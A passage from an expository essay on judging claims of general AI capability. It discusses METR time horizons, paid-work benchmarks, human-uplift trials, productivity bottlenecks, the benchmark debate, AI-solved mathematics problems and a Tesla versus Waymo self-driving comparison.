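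METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after the first review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The study covers one harness and 95 of the 500 tasks, and far stronger models have appeared since. Acceptance seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically reliable when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

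A buyer can still learn from the study that a model scoring 60% on the benchmark will not necessarily fix 60% of a project's reported problems to its maintainers' satisfaction, even if memorised fixes have not inflated the score. The buyer needs to know how many of the fixes require a programmer's attention, and how long that takes.

### How long a task can a system finish?

Repairs in SWE-bench Verified are mostly short. To compare systems on jobs of very different sizes, METR uses the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR records how long skilled people take over each task, or estimates it, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. A simple curve of this kind is

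p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

Suppose a model has a time horizon of 27 hours and b is 1. The model then reaches 80% success only on tasks shorter than 27/4 hours, or a little under seven hours, and 98% only on tasks shorter than 27/49 hours, or about 33 minutes. A company that needs reliable work should therefore ask for the horizon at the success rate it requires. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, which may be a few minutes.

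In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

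The pace of improvement is easier to establish than the length of any one horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which describes an earlier revision of the task set, reports that GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed the tasks and the testing software. Of the 31 tasks in that set that should take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for doubtful human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, and a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

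Multiplying a model's time horizon by ten is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looks, but this matters less for current models, whose horizons are far beyond that range.

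The more serious limitation for a claim of generality is that a time horizon applies only to a particular kind of task, so saying that a model has a 27-hour horizon is incomplete without naming the tasks. In January 2026, METR reported that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models misread the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Some collections of tasks may have no meaningful horizon. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, though expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

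### Work that needs judgement

A program can check the answers to all the tasks behind the 27-hour figure, so developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. They have done this extensively in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in those two fields, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

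METR's November update therefore included tasks where people had to judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

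The researchers were suitable judges of the test designs, since designing such tests is their job and they would use them. But the verdict depends on the standards of one small organisation and gives little idea of how close the models came. On that question, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier as "clearly below" it. A design can presumably clear this bar and still not be worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

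Some of the failures are in choosing what to aim for. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. A benchmark with a fixed scoring rule cannot reveal this weakness, because its makers have already chosen the measure of success.

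Records from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI tested its models on tasks that its employees had assigned. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the models completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. Success varied greatly by kind of work, as the models completed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Success on nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of a few hours on this work, well short of 27 hours.

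Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is wider still. Naam calculates that at 80% success, the horizons benchmarks would predict for the companies' models are 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The direction of the gap is credible, since OpenAI reports one too. Its size is much less certain, because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measuring them. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible as set, an objection Naam discusses. A fair comparison would require data on how often a skilled employee finishes the same assignments in the expected time.

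### Tests built from paid work

Some tests use the kind of work that people are paid to do, which places them between a benchmark of repairs and a trial inside a company. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. A typical task is to prepare a price quotation for a medical equipment supplier. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds.

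Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, compared these two with a third test, APEX-Agents. The scores are from February 2026.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models | Freelancers had done them for clients |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | Written answers | Designs, video, audio and 3D models |
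| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI model applies a list of criteria | People compare the work with a professional's |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026). The score is the share of projects on which the judges found the AI system's work at least as good as the freelancer's. Claude Fable 5 scored the 16.1%, and The Decoder reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

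The latest GDPval results are harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the top Elo rating on its own version of the test, 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are practically level. The ratings rank the models against each other, so they do not show how often any of them matches a professional. For that, the best figure remains GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, made up of 60% wins and 14% ties.

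Task length alone cannot explain why the scores on the three tests differ so much, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and a much lower score than GDPval. The type of output matters more. GDPval mostly asks for documents, which language models produce well, while the Remote Labor Index asks for work that people judge by eye or ear. Some projects on the index also call for professional design programs that did not run in the test environment, so the models had to use weaker substitutes. In the first round, they had only an hour for projects that had taken people 29 hours on average. Later runs allowed more time and included more software, but Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so these obstacles were not the main reason for the low scores.

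APEX-Agents is difficult partly because its tasks were chosen for being hard for models and the relevant files are hidden among unrelated ones. GDPval, unlike most offices, supplies only what the worker needs. About 5% of its tasks require forecasts for periods that are now in the past, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

In all three tests, the system receives complete instructions and delivers its work once, without asking the client questions or responding to comments, so the scores don't measure the share of an occupation that a machine could take over. Brand and Burnham expect systems to become more useful in practice as scores rise, but mainly for isolated tasks, with people spending more of their time delegating work and checking it.

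The cost of checking determines how useful a given score is. Suppose a client lets the system try a project first, checks the result, and hires a freelancer if it is not good enough. This saves money if

cost of the attempt + cost of checking < p × freelancer's fee,

where p is the system's success rate. Projects in the Remote Labor Index cost about $600 on average. At a success rate of 16.1%, the attempt and the check together must cost less than about $97. At 74%, the limit would be $444. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work, which is easier with a distorted video than with a legal memo that omits the most important case.

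### When people use the system

Many products are meant to help people rather than replace them, so their success should be measured by what people achieve with the system. This can be much worse than what the system achieves alone.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of medical cases. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

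When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They were no better than the control group at naming a relevant condition or at choosing what to do. In the conversations, some participants left out important symptoms. In many other cases, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition among several suggestions, and the participant did not pick it out.

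The models had much of the medical knowledge, so the 94.9% could support a claim about use by doctors who enter complete case notes. It doesn't support a claim that the chatbot helps the public, because handling incomplete descriptions is part of that job and the product failed at it. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Only another trial with patients or members of the public could establish that, because medical exam questions don't test how well a model gets information from a user.

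In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks in a real laboratory, a difference well within chance.

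The models may still have helped. When so few people in either group succeed, a trial of this size can easily miss a moderate benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The result does rule out a very large benefit from those models on those tasks. A good written explanation may not be enough for someone who has never handled the equipment.

Experienced users can also gain less than a benchmark suggests. METR found in early 2025 that open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, when the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One reason may be that much of the code that passed the automatic tests would still have needed repair.

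More recent trials often compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is useful evidence for a company deciding whether to upgrade, but it comes from a pilot with a single task. Because nobody worked without AI, the result cannot be combined with the early-2025 slowdown to calculate AI's total benefit.

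### From more code to more software

A firm may not produce more even if all its programmers work faster. Two 2026 studies of programmers measured different outcomes and seem at first to disagree.

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise, so there was no sign that the developers had met the target by submitting code that failed in use.

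Both measures have weaknesses. Developers told to double their number of changes may split their work into smaller pieces, which would raise the count without adding anything. Reversals reveal only faults that somebody notices and considers bad enough to undo. Most of the stylistic problems that METR's maintainers complained about would never lead to a reversal, although they can make the code harder to maintain for years.

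Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), whose work MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

The small rise in releases could mean that much of the extra code was of little value. It could also come from a bottleneck, a slower step elsewhere that limits the whole process. A programmer still has to agree on what to build, wait for a review, test the product and fix what users report. If coding makes up a share s of the work behind a release and becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

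1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

An increase of 180% makes k equal to 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, releases rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), or about 1.3. This matches the measured rise of 30% without assuming that the new code is any worse than the old. Even infinitely fast coding would increase releases by only about 56% if coding's share of the work were the same. The 36% was chosen to fit the measured rise, so the calculation shows only that a bottleneck could explain the whole difference.

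AI companies expect similar limits in their own work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI does not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

A firm can tell a weak system from a bottleneck by recording where individual pieces of work stop. Finished changes that wait a week for a reviewer suggest a shortage of reviewers, while changes that reviewers repeatedly send back suggest a problem with the system or its instructions. Downloads also depend on whether anyone wants another app, which no coding tool controls. The postal company can track its complaints in the same way. If good drafts are piling up on the supervisors' desks, another supervisor will get more letters out,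 but if the supervisors are rewriting most of the drafts, the company needs a better system.

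## Choosing between benchmarks and real work as the test

A system's benchmark score often doesn't match its results in real work, and researchers disagree about which should count as the test of general capability. Some argue that no fixed set of questions can represent an ability as broad as understanding language. Others point out that results in real work depend on many things besides the system.

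### The case against benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that a high score on a benchmark for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" cannot establish a general ability, because each benchmark is a finite collection that particular people assembled for a particular purpose. The paper compares these benchmarks to a museum in the children's story that gives it its title. Grover, a Muppet, visits the museum, which claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. One room holds carrots, another holds things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

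They trace the mistake to a change in how benchmarks were used. In the 1960s, buyers used benchmark programs to choose between computers. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and translation began to compete on shared data with a neutral referee. Both practices compared systems on a stated task. Researchers only later began to present the scores as progress towards general ability.

A test on a random sample of 300 letters can support a claim about millions of others, because a rule determines which letters belong to the population. No such rule exists for "language understanding", so nobody can draw a random sample of it. Raji and colleagues' objection therefore defeats claims with no stated range, but not a claim about postcodes on letters from 50 states. They accept that benchmarks are useful, and they leave AGI aside to concentrate on claims about single abilities such as vision.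 Their objection also applies to field tests. The University of Michigan's study of the sepsis model used real patients, but only at its own hospital, and other hospitals got different results.

A second complaint is that developers train for the test. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite Meta's Llama 4 models. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. Suppose a company has three versions of a model, and each scores 90% on a different test and 70% on the other two. If the company reports only the best score on each test, it can advertise 90% on all three, although each version averages about 77%. This is especially misleading when the company claims that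 its model is general, because no single version has the advertised breadth.

Branford and Kraft's other case is FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, and both organisations kept this secret until OpenAI announced its model o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. None of this shows that it broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check whether it had. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread deliberate cheating is hard to prove and that the field so far has nothing better than benchmarks.

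Measures of real work can become targets too, as when an employer orders developers to double their output. A field test is also harder to renew than a benchmark, because a tester can write new questions but a company cannot replace its customers.

### What benchmarks can establish

Benchmarks give every system the same questions, cost little and can be repeated whenever a vendor releases a new version. Field trials often take longer than a product stays in use. The trial of medical chatbots with members of the public, for example, was published in 2026 but tested models from 2024.

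Benchmarks can also overturn expert opinion. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a speech benchmark from 1987 on which the leading AI methods did no better than simple statistical ones. The result helped cause a long decline in funding. Interest returned after a neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin in 2012.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the usual criticisms, including gaming, misleading comparisons between people and machines, and poor transfer to the real world.

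Hardt argues that benchmarks can rank models, even though they cannot show how well any of them will do elsewhere. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarises the evidence in a piece with the same title as his book. Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image collections. Researchers then built ImageNot, a set of noisy web pictures that resembled ImageNet only in size, and trained the main network designs of the period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets.

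ImageNot provides evidence about network designs, because the researchers retrained every network on the new pictures. But a buyer gets a finished product with whatever training the vendor chose. The study of common-sense benchmarks suggests that rankings of finished language models are less stable. One reason may be that some developers' training data includes far more practice for a given test than others'.

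Even if a benchmark ranked systems reliably, the top one might not be a generalised solution, since the best of ten postcode readers may still misread too many codes. Hardt's argument is a good reason for buyers to draw up a shortlist from benchmarks, but it does not show that the published error rate will hold on their own mail.

### Why field results can mislead

A system's effect at work depends on how much people use it, which in turn depends on law, cost and habit. Suppose two postal companies buy different systems for answering complaints. At the first, 90% of the system's drafts are good, but a union agreement limits its use to 10% of letters. At the second, 45% of the drafts are good, and clerks use the system for 20% of letters. Each system produces good replies to 9% of its company's letters, although the first system's drafts are good twice as often.

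Figures for whole economies have the same weakness. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Over 90% reported that AI had had no effect on employment in the past three years, and 89% reported none on productivity, where the average effect was 0.29%. The survey came out in February 2026, so it is weak evidence about current models. The blog calls the result a new case of the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But the computers of 1987 did work, so productivity statistics can be a poor test of whether a technology works.

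In the newsletter *Understanding AI* on 5 November 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee attributed AI's modest effects outside programming and mathematics more to the systems themselves. He pointed to the gap between the settings in which models train and those in which people work. The gap is small in programming, where a model can practise on real code with a programmer's usual tools, and automatic tests show within minutes whether a fix works. A practice version of a complaints office is much harder to build, because customers leave out facts, colleagues know about unwritten exceptions and the result of a decision may take weeks to appear.

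If this explanation is right, models should do worse on work unlike their training even when nothing prevents people from using them. Some evidence supports this. Models' time horizons are far shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. OpenAI's models also failed more than half of the longer research tasks that employees gave them, and reluctance to use AI cannot explain those failures.

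But the gap cannot be the whole explanation, because effects can be modest even in programming, where AI has increased coding activity far more than releases of finished software. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) predicts modest effects on growth for a decade or two, drawing on the economist Charles Jones, who nevertheless accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. *The AI Revolution Is Running Ahead of the Workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) also finds effects in narrow categories of work but no transformation of the wider economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If they are right, even a very capable system could have little effect on the economy for years.

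To tell the two explanations apart, a company can give the system a random sample of its ordinary tasks, with the same files and permissions an employee would have. Judges then compare its work with employees' work without knowing which is which. If the system does well but the company's output has not changed, the obstacle is probably in the organisation. If the system does badly despite a high benchmark score, a gap like the one Lee describes is more likely. In the example of the two postal companies, this test would reveal the difference between 90% and 45%.

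### Open problems in mathematics

Solving an open mathematical problem is real work, but success is as clearly defined as it is for any benchmark question. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

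Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, accepted in a joint declaration that AI can solve major problems in many fields of the subject. One of them, Hugo Duminil-Copin, had said in an interview published nine months earlier that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026).

An open problem has no known solution, so a system that solves one cannot have memorised the answer, but its success does not show how much of the approach came from other people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

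A list of solved problems also doesn't show how many problems were tried. In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often do not disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost or the human help. If one laboratory solves 20 of the 25 problems it tries and another solves 20 of 1,000, their announcements may look the same.

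Tao points to a better-controlled test called First Proof. Mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems attempted them, using models that were public by 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the answers for correctness and clarity. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. With only ten problems, the 70% success rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 93%. It is also the combined result of four systems, so any one of them may have done worse.

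The harder question is what success in mathematics implies about other work. A computer can check a formal proof, which changes how much a given level of ability can achieve. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^10,000,

or more than 99.99%, and the checker will pick out the correct proof. If the same model wrote 10,000 replies to a difficult complaint with the same success rate, about ten would be good, but a supervisor would have to find them. Developers can also use a checker in training, by rewarding the model for each correct proof. We should therefore expect AI to be further ahead in mathematics than in work that only people can judge.

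However, a checker does not supply ideas, and even a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades would be far beyond blind search. The solved problems are strong evidence of deep ability across much of mathematics, but weaker evidence of general capability. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* notes that the AI industry has committed extraordinary resources to the idea that proving theorems is a key to more general reasoning. Testing that idea would require looking for improvement in fields where the developer had provided no special training, such as judging philosophical arguments, where models recently did worse than people.

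### When a real problem becomes a benchmark

The medallists' declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually teach. The medallists object that AI companies now treat these problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, describes the companies as racing to solve the best-known ones to show what their models can do.

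Goodhart's law applies to real work too. In his essay, Tao explains that the goals of mathematics used to advance together, so progress on one indicated progress on the rest. He divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. AI has greatly accelerated the first two, but its explanations often cover trivial steps at length and the new ideas too briefly. A database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them.

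Some mathematicians reject the idea that understanding is always the main goal. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from people who seek understanding in order to solve problems to people who solve problems in order to understand, and thinks it has been good for mathematics to have both. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind observes that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, and that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. In the same piece, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded the production of papers. Doğan thinks it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for producing papers efficiently.

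The disagreement is about what mathematics is for, and a buyer can decide what it is for in a particular purchase. An engineer who only needs to know whether an equation has a stable solution can use a checked proof even if nobody understands it. A university that wants a system to do a mathematician's job needs evidence on all five stages, but a list of solved problems covers only the first two.

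### The 1911 test

In an open problem, the question is already known, but scientists also have to find the right question. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks models will need to move beyond being "A+ students" to make discoveries (Tech Brew, 2025). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test for AGI that would test the ability to find the right question. Developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

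The test is attractive because the examiners know the answer and the system does not. They could also compare the system's theory with evidence such as Mercury's orbit. By 1911 astronomers knew that the orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law can explain, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

The test would be difficult to run. Later editions and catalogue notes could introduce newer physics into the training data, and a prompt that suggested thinking about gravity and acceleration together would give away a central idea. Einstein had already published that idea by 1911, so the cutoff year determines how much of the discovery is left to make. A failure would also be ambiguous, because the world had produced far less text by 1911 than developers now use, so the system might lack data rather than ability.

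A pass would be impressive evidence that the training method can produce a system capable of discovery. But it would be only one discovery, made by a specially built system whose training differed from that of the product on sale. Developers could also adjust their methods until one version passed, which would make the test another target to optimise for. The evidence would be much stronger if the test were repeated with other discoveries and years, chosen only after the developers had fixed their method.

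### A rule for choosing

The choice of test should depend on the claim being tested. A benchmark can settle a claim if a tester can state which cases count, draw a fair sample of them and judge each answer on its own. Field evidence is needed if the claim is about what happens to people, output or money once the system is in use. A claim that a system can take over a whole job requires both kinds of evidence.

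| Claim | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|
| Reader A misreads fewer postcodes than reader B | A benchmark of fresh envelopes, with the same harness for both |
| The reader misreads fewer than 1% of codes on the company's mail | A random sample of that mail, scored as a private benchmark |
| Clerks answer more complaints with the system | A field trial that compares clerks who have the system with clerks who don't |
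| The system can take over the complaints desk | A benchmark of varied complaints, then a trial that counts all human help and follows up with customers |
| The system can learn most office jobs | Tests on unfamiliar tasks, then trials in several jobs that the vendor did not choose |

Running the benchmark first usually makes sense because it is cheaper, and a system that fails a fair sample of ordinary complaints does not need a six-month trial. If a system passes the benchmark but disappoints in the trial, the company should look at individual cases before blaming either the system or the staff. A trial can also go well because clerks are correcting a poor system's letters, and the company will find out only if it records how much of each letter they rewrite.

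## Worked example: is self-driving solved in general?

Tesla and Waymo both claim to have solved self-driving, but they mean different things by it. Tesla wants software that can drive its cars anywhere, while Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in selected parts of certain cities.

In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would launch a driverless taxi service in Austin, Texas, that June. He called the system "a generalized AI solution" that needs no high-precision local maps, according to the transcript in Steiner's *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (2025). He added that the system already worked beyond Austin and that caution was Tesla's only reason for starting in one city.

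### The two claims in full

A self-driving system's *operating domain* is the set of places and conditions in which it is meant to work. Engineers grade automation partly by this domain. A Level 2 system needs a driver who stays alert, a Level 4 system drives itself without supervision under certain conditions, and a Level 5 system would do so under all conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo at Level 4 and notes that no Level 5 vehicle exists yet. Musk's claim, read literally, comes close to Level 5.

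As earlier sections recommended, each claim should state its range, its standard and the help it allows. The Waymo entries below come mainly from the company's own published safety figures.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Roads across the United States, and later elsewhere | Surface streets in mapped parts of five metropolitan areas |
| Standard | "Way safer" than the average human driver | Fewer injury crashes per mile than people driving in the same areas |
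| Sensors | Cameras | Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses |
| Local maps | None of high precision | Detailed maps that Waymo keeps up to date |
| Remote staff | Not mentioned | Give the car information in unusual situations |
| Supervising driver | None | None |

Written out, the claims are:

*Tesla: With cameras, no detailed local map and nobody supervising, the car can make any ordinary trip on American roads with far fewer crashes per mile than the average human driver.*

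*Waymo: With three kinds of sensor, detailed maps and remote staff, but no driver, the car has fewer injury crashes per mile than people do on the surface streets of its service areas in five metropolitan areas.*

Tesla claims that its system works in a wide range of places, and Waymo claims that its system is reliable, so each can call the other's narrow. Tesla can object that a Waymo is useless outside its mapped areas, while Waymo can object that Tesla's customers may drive anywhere only if they watch the road and are ready to take over.

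Musk may have meant the weaker claim that Tesla uses one method everywhere and does not build a separate system for each city. That would be a claim about design, and it could be true even if the cars drove badly.

### Cameras and maps

Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes a 2019 event at which Tesla set out its case against lidar. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, told the audience that they had driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes. Signs, lane markings and traffic lights are designed for human sight, so cameras should pick up everything a good enough neural network needs. Cameras are also cheap. In 2019 Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car, while a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers. Musk argued that detailed maps make a car brittle, because it will fail when the street no longer matches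 the map.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* replies that lidar measures shapes precisely and that radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The map is only one more input, a kind of memory that helps in poor visibility and lets the car's computer focus on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them left out.

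The comparison with people proves that sight can be enough for a driver with human eyes and a human brain, but not that today's cameras and software are enough. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, though those cars ran older software that required a supervising driver. Waymo's evidence also has a weakness, because removing lidar from a system designed around it is a harsher test than building a system without it from the start. Axios points out that Waymo's argument favours the company with the longest record, and concludes that the argument does not settle the debate.

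The need for a map limits where a self-driving car can go, because somebody has to map each new place. Lidar raises the price of the car but works in a new city on the first day. A tester could check Musk's point about brittleness by comparing Waymo's crash rate on streets that have changed since the last map update with its rate on unchanged streets.

### What a new city costs

If a driving system transfers well, each new city should take less work than the one before. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. By September 2026 it was in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The first four cities took about four years and the next ten took less than two. In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its existing service areas within about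 a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

One would expect this if most of what the system learned in Phoenix also worked in Nashville. But openings are only a loose measure of transfer, because a rich company can speed them up by hiring more mapping crews and test drivers. Better evidence would be the mapping hours, supervised test miles and software changes each city needed before its first driverless ride, and the crash rate in the months after.

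Tesla has opened area by area, although a company that needs no maps could in principle open everywhere at once. Its Austin pilot began in June 2025 with safety monitors in the passenger seats, inside a fixed area that Miller puts at about 245 square miles. Its Houston area was about the same size in October 2026. In April 2026 Musk said that customers' cars would get unsupervised driving gradually, "as we feel like a particular geography is confirmed to be safe". He blamed the slow pace on complex intersections, bad road markings and weather, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026).

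So Tesla also has work to do in each new place, though the work is checking rather than mapping. A sensible company might check each place even if its system were fully general, since it could not know that beforehand. Law also affects where Tesla operates. Most of its taxis run in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. But until Tesla has checked a place, the claim that the system works there is a prediction. A restricted service area also makes it hard for outsiders to tell how far a company has tuned its software to local streets.

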